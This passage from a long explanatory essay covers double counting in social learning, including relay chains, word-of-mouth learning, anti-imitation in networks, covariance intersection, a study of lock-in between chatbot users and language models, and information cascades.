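That earlier opinion is an independent impression, which the wiki entry *Independent impression* defines as a belief formed without deferring to other people's beliefs. An all-things-considered belief also takes those beliefs into account. The entry traces the idea to a 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias. Salamon and Rayhawk took it up in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), proposing that people distinguish impressions based on evidence they have verified themselves from beliefs that also draw on others' impressions.

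Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, suggests saying, for example, that the probability is 0.8 "by my lights" but 0.6 after accounting for other people's views. He thinks the first number is usually more useful to report because it helps others combine opinions without double counting, while the second is mostly for private use. *Share Impressions Before Credences* warns that people can bias a discussion if they update on each other's views before speaking.

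This norm makes the naive agents' mistaken assumption true. In the earlier example with one high signal followed by two low ones, the naive third agent ended at 0.5 because the second agent's report already contained the first signal. If the second agent had reported her independent impression of 0.3, the third agent would have reached the correct answer, 0.3, by adding log-odds.

An independent impression still contains a prior. The two people who moved from 20% to 50% had not heard from anyone, so their reports of 50% were independent impressions, but a receiver still has to divide the odds in each report by the shared prior odds to get the likelihood ratio.

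It can also be hard to tell an impression from a belief. Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, points out that evidence can be more or less indirect, and asks whether something he recently looked up in an encyclopedia would count as his impression or his belief. Double counting is a risk if the receiver may get the same information from someone else, so two people who learned a fact from the same encyclopedia should say so, whether they call their opinions impressions or beliefs.

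In a line where each agent hears only her immediate predecessor, the all-things-considered belief is a better report than the impression alone. If the second agent passed on only her own impression, the third would never learn what the first had seen. A sender who doesn't know whether her receiver also hears from earlier agents can report both her impression and her all-things-considered belief, as Lewis does in his example.

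## When the last agent's estimate becomes everyone's prior

Suppose management in the firm announces its estimate at the end of each round, and everyone from the junior worker up starts the next round from that estimate instead of her own. This is word-of-mouth learning, which Krishnamurthy and Rojas study in their chain of Kalman filters. As before, only the first agent observes the state, and relay noise enters at every step.

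Since the prior is public, each receiver knows what to subtract from her predecessor's estimate before she divides by the gain. She counts nothing twice, and the precision she claims is correct. But the agents learn very slowly, because each sender gives new evidence less weight as the public prior improves. Her message then contains less of that evidence, and the same relay noise obscures more of it.

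### Two agents

Let the state be fixed and all noise variances be 1, and let T be the precision of the public prior at the start of a round. The first agent's gain is 1/(1 + T). By the formula for the noise in a receiver's reading, the second agent's reading has variance 1 + 1/gain², or 1 + (1 + T)². She adds the precision of this reading to that of the prior:

new T = T + 1 / (1 + (1 + T)²)

If T starts at 1, the first round adds 0.2 to it and the second adds 0.17. Once T reaches 10, a round adds only 0.008, although the first agent's observation still has a precision of 1.

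When T is large, each round adds about 1/T² to T, which raises T³ by about 3T² × 1/T² = 3. After k rounds, T³ is about 3k, so T is about (3k)^(1/3). The table compares this approximation with the exact recursion and with an agent who observes the state directly.

| Rounds | T, approximation | T, exact | Precision with direct observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 101 |
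| 1,000 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 144 | 143 | 1,000,001 |

In the long run, doubling the precision takes eight times as many rounds, and raising it tenfold takes a thousand times as many. T still grows without limit. If it stayed below some limit, the first agent's gain would stay above some positive amount, so every round would add at least a fixed amount and T would eventually pass that limit.

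The second agent would do even worse here with a private prior, because her precision could then never exceed 1.58. In word-of-mouth learning, the first agent must discard most of what she has learned at the end of each round. After 1,000 rounds her gain is still about 1/14, compared with about 1/1,000 with a private prior.

### A market that learns from itself

Vives (1993), in *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?*, found the same cube-root growth in a market model. Firms are uncertain about a parameter that affects them all, and the market price reveals information about it only through the firms' actions. As firms learn more about the parameter, they respond less to their private information, so the next price reveals less of it.

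*Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) contains a simpler version. Successive generations of agents try to predict an unknown quantity. Each agent has a private signal and sees a noisy public record of the average prediction in every earlier period. If all members of a generation receive the same signal, the precision of the public record follows the two-agent recursion exactly, with the generation in place of the first agent and the public record in place of the second.

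For noises of any size, the precision after many rounds is about

(3 × relay precision × observation precision² × k)^(1/3)

where the relay precision is one divided by the variance of the relay noise. Better equipment therefore raises the precision but not the rate at which it grows. Doubling the relay precision multiplies the result by 1.26. Doubling the observation precision multiplies it by 1.59, because the sender also gives a better observation more weight.

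A better public prior can leave the group worse informed later. In a variant where the errors in the agents' private signals average out, suppose each private signal has precision 1 and the noise in the public record has variance 0.1. The public precision after one round is 4.9 if the prior has precision 0.5, but only 3.5 if the prior has precision 1, because the agents rely more on the prior.

Learning can also stop altogether if agents have to pay for their observations. Vives describes a result obtained with Burguet in which agents buy private precision to minimize the sum of their squared error and their costs. For an agent with a prior of precision T, a little extra precision reduces the squared error by 1/T² per unit. If the first unit costs 0.01, nobody buys any once T reaches 10, so the public prior stops improving.

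Vives suggests that slow learning of this kind might explain why the labour needed to build the nth airframe of a given type falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), or about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. The model predicts the same exponent if workers are trying to coordinate on an unknown best method and costs are proportional to their squared error. This is weak evidence for the model, since many other processes could produce a similar curve, and other studies find falls of up to 30% per doubling, which would need an exponent of about −1/2.

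### Longer chains

Adding a third agent slows learning much further. The second agent's reading has a noise variance of about T², so her gain is about 1/T³. The third agent's reading has a noise variance that scales with the inverse square of that gain, or about T⁶. Each round then adds about 1/T⁶ to the precision T, which raises T⁷ by about 7, so T grows in proportion to k^(1/7).

Each further agent roughly doubles the power of T in the noise. Krishnamurthy and Rojas prove that with m agents the precision of the public prior grows in proportion to

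k^(1/(2^m − 1))

Their abstract gives the exponent as 2^m − 1 instead of its reciprocal, which would mean that longer chains learn faster. The next table shows exact results for chains with an initial precision of 1 and unit noises.

| Agents | Long-run growth of precision | Precision after 1,000 rounds | Factor by which rounds must increase to raise precision tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 1,001 | 10 |
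| 2 | k^(1/3) | 13.4 | 1,000 |
| 3 | k^(1/7) | 2.8 | 10 million |
| 4 | k^(1/15) | 1.2 | 10¹⁵ |

With four agents, the firm knows hardly more after a thousand observations than it did before the first. Each agent correctly calculates the best estimate she can from the information she has, but none chooses her estimate so that the next agent can learn from it.

### Giving the prior less weight

Krishnamurthy and Rojas propose that all agents except the last treat the public prior as less precise than it is. In round k, these agents multiply its variance by a factor proportional to k. The prior's true precision keeps growing, but the precision they use levels off. Their gains then stay above zero, each round adds about the same amount of information, and the last agent's precision grows in proportion to k, as it would with direct observation.

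The last agent has to use the prior's true precision. If she discounted it too, she would keep replacing accumulated evidence with the latest noisy reading, and her estimate would never settle. She also has to know how much the others discount, because that determines the gains she and the other receivers divide by.

In the two-agent case, suppose the first agent multiplies the prior's variance by k itself. If T grows as c × k, she treats the prior as having precision c, so each round adds 1/(1 + (1 + c)²). That increase must equal c, so c = 0.353 and the precision is about 353 after 1,000 rounds.

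She could also ignore the prior and send her observation, which would make her gain 1. The second agent's reading would contain one unit of observation noise and one of relay noise, so its variance would be 2 and each round would add a precision of 1/2. After 1,000 rounds the total precision would be about 500. In a chain of m agents the noise variances would add up to m, and the total precision would be about 1,000/m.

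For the last agent, then, ignoring the prior is better than discounting it. The first agent's own estimates suffer, though:

| First agent's use of the public prior | Last agent's precision after 1,000 rounds | First agent's error variance in round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 13.4 | 0.07 |
| Variance multiplied by k | 353 | 0.55 |
| None | 501 | 1 |

The first agent avoids this problem if she can report one number and act on another. She could report her raw observation, which is an independent impression, and use the accurate public prior for her own decisions. She cannot do this when the others learn only from her actions. A farmer who wants to show her neighbours what her private evidence suggests would have to plant accordingly, even if the public record supported a different choice.

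Vives considers a planner in that situation who chooses how much weight agents give their private signals. The planner wants to minimize everyone's squared errors, discounting future errors somewhat. At any given level of public precision, the planner gives private signals more weight than the agents would choose. In one simulated example, the agents' own choices cause a relative welfare loss of about 25%. But even under the planner, precision grows only as k^(1/3). Keeping a fixed weight on private signals would restore normal growth, but people would keep making large errors long after the public record had become accurate, and for the planner those errors outweigh the benefit to later generations.

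The two results differ because the researchers had different aims. Krishnamurthy and Rojas ask how quickly the last agent can learn, so the other agents' poor estimates don't count against the remedy. A firm in which only management acts on the estimate is close to their case, while a community of farmers who watch one another is closer to Vives's case.

Discounting by a smaller power of k gives intermediate results. Under Krishnamurthy and Rojas's general theorem, if the first of two agents multiplies the prior's variance by the square root of k, the precision grows as k^(2/3).

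### Hierarchies with many branches

In most organizations, more than one person collects information. Da Col and Rojas extend the analysis to a tree-shaped hierarchy. The agents at the ends of the branches observe the state. Every other agent hears only from her direct subordinates, with relay noise, weights their readings by precision, and passes her estimate upwards. The agent at the top, called the root, announces her estimate, and all the others replace their own estimates with it.

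The state may consist of several numbers, and in each round the observers measure some combination of them. The combinations must vary enough over time to reveal every number. The noises must also be uncorrelated, as before, and have constant variances.

Da Col and Rojas prove that the error variance at the root falls in proportion to k^(−β). The only feature of the tree's shape that affects β is the smallest number of relays between an observer and the root. The exponent also depends on how agents scale their messages, which a parameter η between 0 and 1 describes. At η = 1, agents send their estimates at the natural scale. At lower values, agents with noisier readings send smaller numbers, which makes relay noise more harmful.

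| Relays on the shortest route | β when η = 0 | β when η = 1/2 | β when η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/11 | 1/9 | 1/7 |
| Three | 1/43 | 1/27 | 1/15 |

The last column matches Krishnamurthy and Rojas's rates for chains of one to four agents. With one relay, η makes no difference, because the observers' own noise and the scale of their messages are both constant.

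Only the shortest route matters. Suppose, for example, that the root hears from one observer directly and from another through an intermediary. If all noises have variance 1 and the public prior has precision 10, the noise variance is 122 for the direct reading and about 1.5 million for the indirect one. The root therefore gives the direct reading about 12,000 times as much weight, and this ratio grows as the public prior becomes more precise.

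Extra observers at the same distance help only a little. If n observers each report directly to the root, each round adds about n/T², so T is about (3nk)^(1/3). Hiring 1,000 junior workers instead of one raises the precision only tenfold, as would waiting 1,000 times as long.

Large groups don't solve the problem in other models of social learning either. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) studies rational agents who repeatedly see one another's actions, and shows that their learning speed stays below a fixed limit however many agents there are. If they could pool their signals, the speed would grow in proportion to group size. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) extends such a limit to social networks. Whatever the network and the agents' strategies, the rate at which the slowest learner stops choosing wrong actions cannot exceed a constant that doesn't depend on group size.

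### How soon the slow rates apply

The exponents in Da Col and Rojas's theorem describe long-run behavior and can mislead about any period that matters in practice. In the paper's numerical examples, two trees estimate the two unknown coefficients of a wave over 100,000 rounds, and at the end the errors are still falling faster than the theorem's long-run rate. This is because the formulas for the noise also contain lower powers of T, which matter until T is large. In a deep hierarchy, T grows so slowly that this takes a very long time.

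The three-agent chain shows the same effect. After 1,000 rounds, its precision is still only 2.8, but it is growing roughly as k^0.19, where the theorem gives k^0.14. An engineer who estimated the exponent from those rounds would overestimate later growth.

Da Col and Rojas suggest three ways to speed up learning:

- **Shorten the route.** Removing a relay from the shortest path to the root raises the exponent. Letting agents higher up observe the state directly should do even more, because no improvement in the public prior can weaken a direct observation.
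- **Change the protocol.** Agents below the root can discount the public prior, as in Krishnamurthy and Rojas's chain.
- **Forget.** Everyone can treat the public estimate as somewhat out of date in each round. Gains then stay above zero, but so does the error, so this suits a state that changes.

The theorem covers removing a relay but none of the other changes. Da Col and Rojas expect direct observation and discounting to work in trees, but they haven't proved it. Vives's result in the market model gives some support for direct observation, since learning there returns to its normal rate if a fixed share of agents are perfectly informed. These agents have nothing to learn from the public record, so they never put less weight on their own information.

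Even very noisy observations of her own would eventually give the last agent more information than the reports she receives. If the second agent in the two-agent chain could make her own observation in each round with noise variance 100, these observations would contribute a precision of 10 over 1,000 rounds, less than the 13.4 she reaches from reports. Over a million rounds they would contribute 10,000, compared with 143 from reports alone.

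### A state that keeps changing

In most applications, the state changes within a million rounds. Da Col and colleagues use the same three-agent example to compare word-of-mouth and private-prior learning when the state changes between rounds.

The table shows the variance, in steady state, of each agent's prediction at the start of a round and of her estimate after she hears the latest report. The prediction variances come from the paper, except that the third agent's private-prior value is corrected to 3.24, as before. The estimate variances follow from the paper's formulas.

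| Agent | Prediction, private priors | Prediction, word of mouth | Estimate, private priors | Estimate, word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 2.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.79 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 1.99 |

Word of mouth helps the third agent and harms the first. The first agent could predict the state with a variance of 1.55, but she has to adopt a public prior with a variance of 2.79. Because she trusts this prior less, her gain rises from 0.61 to 0.74, which makes her message to the second agent less noisy. The second agent's gain also rises, from 0.38 to 0.50, and the report that reaches the third agent has a noise variance of 6.9 instead of 10.6.

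The second agent makes worse predictions, but according to the formulas her estimates are almost exactly as good, because the clearer message makes up for the poorer prior. In Da Col and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 rounds, the mean squared error of her estimates was 1.49 by word of mouth and 1.58 with private priors, a difference probably due to chance.

The early agents here behave much as they do when they deliberately discount the prior. In both cases, a less confident sender is easier to learn from. But here the first agent's prior really is worse, because everyone's prior comes from the agent furthest from the evidence.

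Da Col and colleagues explain the last agent's advantage informally and show it in this one example, but it holds in general once both systems have settled down. Suppose the public prior were no more precise than the last agent's private prior would have been. Every earlier agent would then use a less precise prior than her private one, so all the gains before the last agent would be higher and the last agent's reading would be less noisy. A less noisy reading in every round would give the last agent a more precise prior than her private one, which contradicts the assumption. The first agent always loses, because the public prior depends on a noisier reading than her own.

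This argument assumes that the chain settles down, which Da Col and colleagues prove for private priors. For word of mouth, they prove that the public prior has exactly one positive steady-state variance for any number of agents. They also prove that the variance converges to this value when there are two agents. For three or more, they have only simulations, in which it converged from every starting point they tried.

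## Evidence that arrives by several paths or returns to its source

In a word-of-mouth chain, the agents share a public prior, so each knows what to subtract. In a network, one agent's evidence can reach another through several reports at once, and what the recipient must subtract depends on who heard from whom.

### Two reports with one source

Agent 1 receives a signal and tells agents 2 and 3 what she believes. They each add a signal of their own and report to agent 4, who also hears from agent 1 directly. Let the prior be even, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the log-odds that the three signals justify. The reports are

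L₁ = x₁

L₂ = x₁ + x₂

L₃ = x₁ + x₃

Agent 4 wants to count each signal once. She can do this by adding the reports of agents 2 and 3 and subtracting that of agent 1:

L₂ + L₃ − L₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

She then adds her own signal. A naive agent would add all three reports and count x₁ three times, once for each path it takes to reach her.

For example, suppose each signal is correct with probability 0.7, agent 1 reports 0.7, and agents 2 and 3 both report 0.5. Leaving aside agent 4's own signal, the naive sum gives 0.7. But agents 2 and 3 reported 0.5 after hearing 0.7, so both must have received low signals. With one high signal and two low ones, the correct belief is 0.3, as the subtraction gives. If agent 1 had reported 0.3 and the other two had still reported 0.5, the correct belief would have been 0.7.

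So if the reports of agents 2 and 3 stay the same, the more strongly agent 1 believes in the high state, the less agent 4 should believe in it. Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation. Agent 1's signal is evidence for the high state, but the reports of agents 2 and 3 already include it. If her signal is stronger and their reports are unchanged, their own signals must each be weaker by the same amount, so the three signals together are weaker evidence for the high state.

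Eyster and Rabin give the example of a tourist who sees locals queueing outside a café and later learns that the local newspaper gave it top marks. If the locals read the same review, the review may explain the queue, which is then weaker evidence of what they thought of the food. When the review is clearly better than the queue had led her to expect, the tourist should lower her opinion of the café.

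The same logic applies to Eyster and Rabin's doctors, who see earlier prescriptions but not their results. Compare two histories of one drug, with the same cure rates as before:

- In the first period, one doctor tries the drug and keeps prescribing it. In the second, all 11 doctors try it, and only two give it up, each after six patients.
- In the first period, nobody tries the drug. In the second, four doctors try it. Three give it up after one patient and the fourth keeps it.

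A rational doctor in the third period should use the drug only in the second case. In the first case, the 11 doctors were copying the earlier doctor, so their choice to try the drug is not evidence that it works. The two who gave it up must have seen 12 failures between them. In the second case, nobody had an example to copy, so the doctor who kept using the drug must have seen a recovery.

The correct belief can even lie on the opposite side of 50% from every report. If agent 1 reports 5/6 and agents 2 and 3 report 2/3, the odds are 5, 2 and 2, and the correct combination is 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8, or a probability of 4/9. Or suppose that three people each report 60%, and three others, who have seen those reports, also report 60%. Without evidence of their own, the second three would have gone up to 77%, so they must all have found evidence against the claim. Pooling all six signals gives 8/35,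 or about 23%. (Eyster and Rabin's draft prints 25%.)

Eyster and Rabin show that such cases are common. When agents can recover all the relevant information from what they see, some agent must anti-imitate if and only if the network contains the four-agent pattern above, in which the last agent sees both the common source and two people who drew on it separately. The pattern is absent when people act one at a time and see all earlier actions, because the latest report already contains the information in all the others. But it appears if people act two at a time, or if each person sees all her predecessors except the most recent. In the ​latter case, an agent far down the line should imitate roughly a third of her predecessors, anti-imitate a third and ignore the rest. If people act three at a time, the correct weights on successive earlier groups, starting with the latest, are 1, −2, 4,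 −8 and so on.

In the published version of the paper, Eyster and Rabin conclude that a rational person imitates "on net, at most one person" in any connected group. For example, Agent 4's weights of 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. Finding that people follow others is therefore weak evidence about whether they learn rationally, and Eyster and Rabin advise researchers to test whether people follow others too much.

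### Finding the weights in any network

*Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) gives a general method for removing double counting, or data incest, from a network. The method treats the same person at two different times as two agents. Information cannot travel back in time, so a network drawn this way never contains a loop.

The weights have to satisfy one condition. For every earlier signal that reaches the receiver, by whatever route, the weights on all the reports that contain it must add up to 1. The receiver can find them by working backwards:

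1. She lists the agents whose signals reach her, starting with the latest.
2. For each one, she adds up the weights she has already given to later agents whose reports contain that agent's signal.
3. She subtracts this sum from 1. The result is the agent's weight.

In the example, agents 2 and 3 each get a weight of 1, because neither agent's report contains the other's signal. Both reports contain agent 1's signal, so agent 1 gets 1 − 2 = −1. In a single line, the same steps give the immediate predecessor a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

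Krishnamurthy and Hoiles write this as a matrix equation. Let T be a table with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i's signal reaches agent j, a 1 wherever i = j, and 0 elsewhere. Let t be the list that shows in the same way whose signals reach the receiver. The weights w solve Tw = t, so

w = T⁻¹t

For a quantity with Gaussian noise, the weights apply to each report's precision and to its mean multiplied by its precision.

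If the prior is not neutral, agents should first remove it from each report, as they would in a single line. Otherwise, the number of times the receiver counts the prior equals the sum of the weights. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so the receiver correctly counts the prior once. But two unconnected senders would each get a weight of 1, and the receiver would count the prior twice.

The method also assumes that earlier agents have counted each signal once. If one of them has not, the receiver needs different weights to undo that agent's error.

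The weights depend only on who heard from whom, not on what anyone said. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles suggest that a review site could do the calculation for its users and show each a rating free of double counting. One administrator could compute the weights without seeing any opinions, and another could combine the opinions without seeing the network.

Their example is a poll that asks people who is ahead, rather than whom they support. One voter influences six others, who report to a pollster. Each person's private observation identifies the leading candidate with probability 0.8. The first voter's observation favours candidate B, the other six favour A, and the pollster's own favours B. For each of the six, the first voter's opinion cancels the private observation, so all six report a 50% chance that A is ahead. A naive pollster therefore relies only on her own observation and puts A's chance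 of being ahead at 20%.

Six of the eight observations favour A and two favour B, so pooling them gives odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1, that A is ahead. To get this answer, the pollster has to weight each of the six reports by 1 and the first voter's opinion by −5. If she cannot reach the first voter, the six reports are useless to her. All six voters reporting 50% is equally likely whichever candidate leads, because it happens when the first voter was wrong and all the others were right, or the reverse.

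### When an agent sees too little

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles prove that a receiver can remove double-counted information exactly if and only if it hears directly from every agent whose weight is not zero.

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy give a small network in which removing the overlap can fail. Agents 1 and 2 both inform agents 3 and 4, who both inform agent 5. If agent 5 also hears directly from agents 1 and 2, she can remove the overlap exactly by giving the reports of agents 1 to 4 weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the link from agent 2 to agent 5 is missing, she cannot, because she can't tell how much of what agents 3 and 4 report came from agent 2.

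The loss may still be small. Suppose the agents are estimating a quantity with no prior, and each of the first four makes one observation with precision 1. With the missing link, agent 5 could reach a precision of 4. Without it she can reach 3.67, but she then has to know how precise each observation was as well as who heard from whom.

Often a receiver knows neither. She may suspect that two reports overlap without having any idea by how much. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised a rule for this situation, called covariance intersection, in the 1990s. For reports A and B on a single quantity, the receiver chooses a number w between 0 and 1 and computes

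combined precision = w × precision of A + (1 − w) × precision of B

combined mean = (w × precision of A × mean of A + (1 − w) × precision of B × mean of B) / combined precision

This rule averages the two precisions, whereas the usual update adds them. If neither sender overstates her precision, the rule never overstates the precision of the combined estimate, however strongly the errors in A and B are correlated.

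The proof is short for a single quantity. Let a and b be the precisions of the two reports and P the combined precision. The combined error is largest when the two errors always move together, and its variance is then

(w√a + (1 − w)√b)² / P²

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the numerator is at most wa + (1 − w)b, which is P. The variance is therefore at most 1/P, the variance the receiver claims.

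The four-agent example shows the harm of double counting if we remove the link from agent 1 to agent 4. Suppose the first three agents each make one observation with precision 1, and nobody has a prior. Agents 2 and 3 each report the average of their own observation and agent 1's, with precision 2.

| What agent 4 does | Precision she claims | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the two reports as independent | 4 | 2.67 |
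| Uses covariance intersection with w = 1/2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Averages the reports and allows for the known overlap | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Hears from agent 1 as well and subtracts her report | 3 | 3 |

When two reports estimate a single quantity, covariance intersection never assigns the combined estimate more precision than the better report has, and it reaches that precision by ignoring the other report. If ten independent reports each have precision 2, the receiver should claim a precision of 20, but under this rule she can claim only 2.

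It does better when each report is more precise in a different direction. Suppose one report locates a ship with precision 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and the other with precision 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south. With w = 1/2, the receiver's combined estimate has precision 2.5 in both directions. Its two error variances add up to 0.8, compared with 1.25 for either report alone and 0.4 if she could safely treat the reports as independent.

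The rule happens to be ideal in the firm where only the junior worker observes the world. Each manager has a prior of precision 1 and receives a report of precision 2, and the best choice of w correctly ignores the prior and keeps the report. But the guarantee fails if the first manager has already double counted.

### An estimate that comes back

When two agents talk back and forth, an agent's own evidence can return to her. We can apply the removal method here by treating her earlier and later selves as separate agents. If her colleague's reply already includes her earlier report, the reply gets a weight of 1 and her earlier belief gets 1 − 1 = 0. She should therefore replace her old estimate with the reply and add only what she has observed since that report.

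Suppose instead that both agents add every message to what they already have. Both start with the same estimate, which has precision 1. The first sends it to the second, who now claims a precision of 2. He replies, and she claims 1 + 2 = 3. Each new claim is the sum of the previous two:

1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...

These are the Fibonacci numbers. They reach 13 after five messages, which matches the thirteenfold precision of Li's two estimators, and 17,711 after 20 messages. The claimed variance falls towards zero, although neither agent has observed anything new.

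If the agents begin with different evidence, the exchange distorts the mean too. Suppose the first agent observes 0 and the second observes 10, each with precision 1, so the correct estimate is 5. If the first agent speaks first, the second moves to 5, the first then moves to 3.33, the second to 4, and both approach 3.82. The first speaker's observation gets 62% of the weight because her partner counts it before she counts his.

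Covariance intersection would prevent the false confidence, since averaging 1 and 1 always gives 1. The agents could also subtract whatever they had last received from each other before replying. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm for combining evidence across a network, works this way and gives exact answers when the network has no loops. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles note that with loops it is only approximate, because it counts some messages too often. In a ring of three agents, for example, one agent's evidence can pass through both of the others and return to her from the second, and none of them recognizes it as hers.

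### People and a language model that learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study whether a feedback loop between chatbot users and the language model behind the chatbot could entrench a false belief in a whole population. Developers train the model on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what they read in its answers, and developers then train the next version on what those people write.

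In the paper's mathematical model, N agents estimate a quantity that does not change. In every round, each agent makes an observation and updates two beliefs. Her private belief is the average of her own observations. Her aggregate belief also includes the aggregate beliefs that she heard from others in the previous round, and it is the only one that others can see. Its precision is

aggregate precision of i = private precision of i + the sum of wᵢⱼ × previous aggregate precision of j, over all other agents j

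The number wᵢⱼ is agent i's trust in agent j. At 0 she ignores him, at 1 she accepts his claimed precision in full, and in between she discounts it. These numbers form the trust matrix. Agents use the same weights to combine their means. No agent subtracts what she contributed earlier, so she counts evidence again when it returns to her.

In the case of the chatbot, one agent is the language model and the other N − 1 are users who don't talk to each other. The language model gives each user's belief a trust of λ₁, which represents the strength of its training on user data. Each user gives the language model a trust of λ₂. If the precision of the language model's belief rises by one unit, each user's rises by λ₂, and two rounds after the first rise the language model gets back

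(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the expression above exceeds 1, claimed precision grows exponentially while genuine observations arrive at a steady rate, so the early observations dominate forever. For trust matrices in general, the threshold is a spectral radius of 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run growth factor per round when agents keep passing their beliefs around. Here it is the square root of the expression above. Everyone eventually learns the truth if it is below 1, but some agents settle on a false value with certainty if it is above 1.

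With 100 users and one language model, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. The next table uses Qiu and colleagues' equations to calculate the consequences for the precision of the language model's aggregate belief, in units of one observation. The language model also makes observations in these equations, so perfect pooling would add 101 units per round.

| Trust in each direction | Return after two rounds | Claimed precision | Actual precision |
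|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Rises by 8 per round | Rises by 29 per round |
| 0.095 | 0.90 | Rises by 108 per round | Rises by 58 per round |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Rises by about 10% per round | Stops at about 1,270 |

At a trust of 0.05, the discount more than offsets the double counting, and the language model's belief is underconfident. At 0.095, the belief is overconfident but still approaches the truth. At 0.11, the belief never becomes more accurate than an average of about 1,270 observations, which the group collects in 13 rounds. Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times on each side of the threshold and found the same pattern. With a return of 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth, and with 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

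The main text mistakenly states the theorem for each agent's private mean. That cannot be right, because the average of an agent's own observations approaches the truth whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate belief, and the theorem makes sense when read that way. A locked-in agent's private mean still approaches the truth, but its weight in her belief shrinks to zero.

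According to the theorem, every agent also goes wrong if the spectral radius is above 1 and the trust matrix is invertible, but this is true only if the agents are connected. Two pairs of agents that never communicate with each other can form an invertible matrix, and if only one pair has a spectral radius above 1, the other still learns the truth. The result for chatbots is unaffected because the language model connects all the users.

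How far the result applies to real chatbots depends on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. If λ₁ stayed constant, any sufficiently large population would cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If training likewise gave the users a combined weight of 1 however many there were, the return would be λ₂, which would exceed 1 only if users gave the language model's claimed precision more than full weight.

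Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI language model, played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline will benefit the young. It also played an authority that read the group's opinions and advised each person. Another language model scored the opinions from 0 to 1. The group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, including one where opinions had started in two opposing camps.

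The simulation is weak evidence for the theorem. The instructions described the authority as having expertise and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, which favours agreement at an extreme. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, so it could not show whether a loop overwhelms evidence. The topics also have no agreed answer, so we cannot call the final belief false. Qiu and colleagues say they want to run simulations in which new evidence competes with the authority.

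The study's evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations over a year between 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop between users and models narrows people's thinking, the trend in variety should bend downwards when a newly trained version replaces an old one. On the study's main measure, this happened at all three replacements that could be studied.

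Other results were less clear. Over the whole year, the variety of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the heaviest users individually. The estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of variety, but it was statistically significant on only two, which did not include their main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety dropped when versions changed. Other changes over the same period could be responsible. Loss of variety is also a weaker condition than lock-in, and the data do not show what users believed or how confident they were, so they cannot be used to tell whether anyone double counted. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how strongly fact-checking, and abilities that language models acquire without human data, would counteract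 the loop. They propose randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

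## How double counting differs from an information cascade

A group can settle on a false belief even if nobody double counts information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can happen when agents see what their predecessors chose but not the evidence behind the choices. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. In an information cascade, each agent has good reason to ignore her own signal and copy her predecessor's action. From the outside, a cascade looks just like a line of naive agents who all make the same choice.

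### How a cascade starts

One version of the standard economic model has two equally likely states and signals that are right 70% of the time. Each agent sees all earlier actions and picks high or low, trying to match the state. Everyone is rational and knows that the others are too.

The first agent follows her signal, so the second can infer it. If the second agent's signal agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and she is indifferent. If indifferent agents follow their own signals, the second agent's action reveals her signal as well.

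If the first two agents both chose high, the third knows that both had high signals. She chooses high even if her own signal is low, because high signals outnumber low ones two to one. Her action therefore gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, so she also chooses high, as does everyone after her. If the first two agents disagreed, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as one action has been chosen two more times than the other.

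To find how often it is wrong, we can take the agents in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability 0.49 and wrong ones with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair starts afresh. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

A cascade has almost always begun by the eleventh agent, because the chance that five pairs in a row disagree is 0.42⁵, or 1.3%. After that, adding more agents doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who could pool a hundred signals would be right more than 99.99% of the time, but the hundredth agent is right only about 84.5% of the time. The order of the signals also matters, because if the first two are high, everyone chooses high even if the next 98 are low.

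In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues have indifferent agents toss a coin instead. The second agent's action is then weaker evidence of her signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 24.7%.

### The same actions with different beliefs

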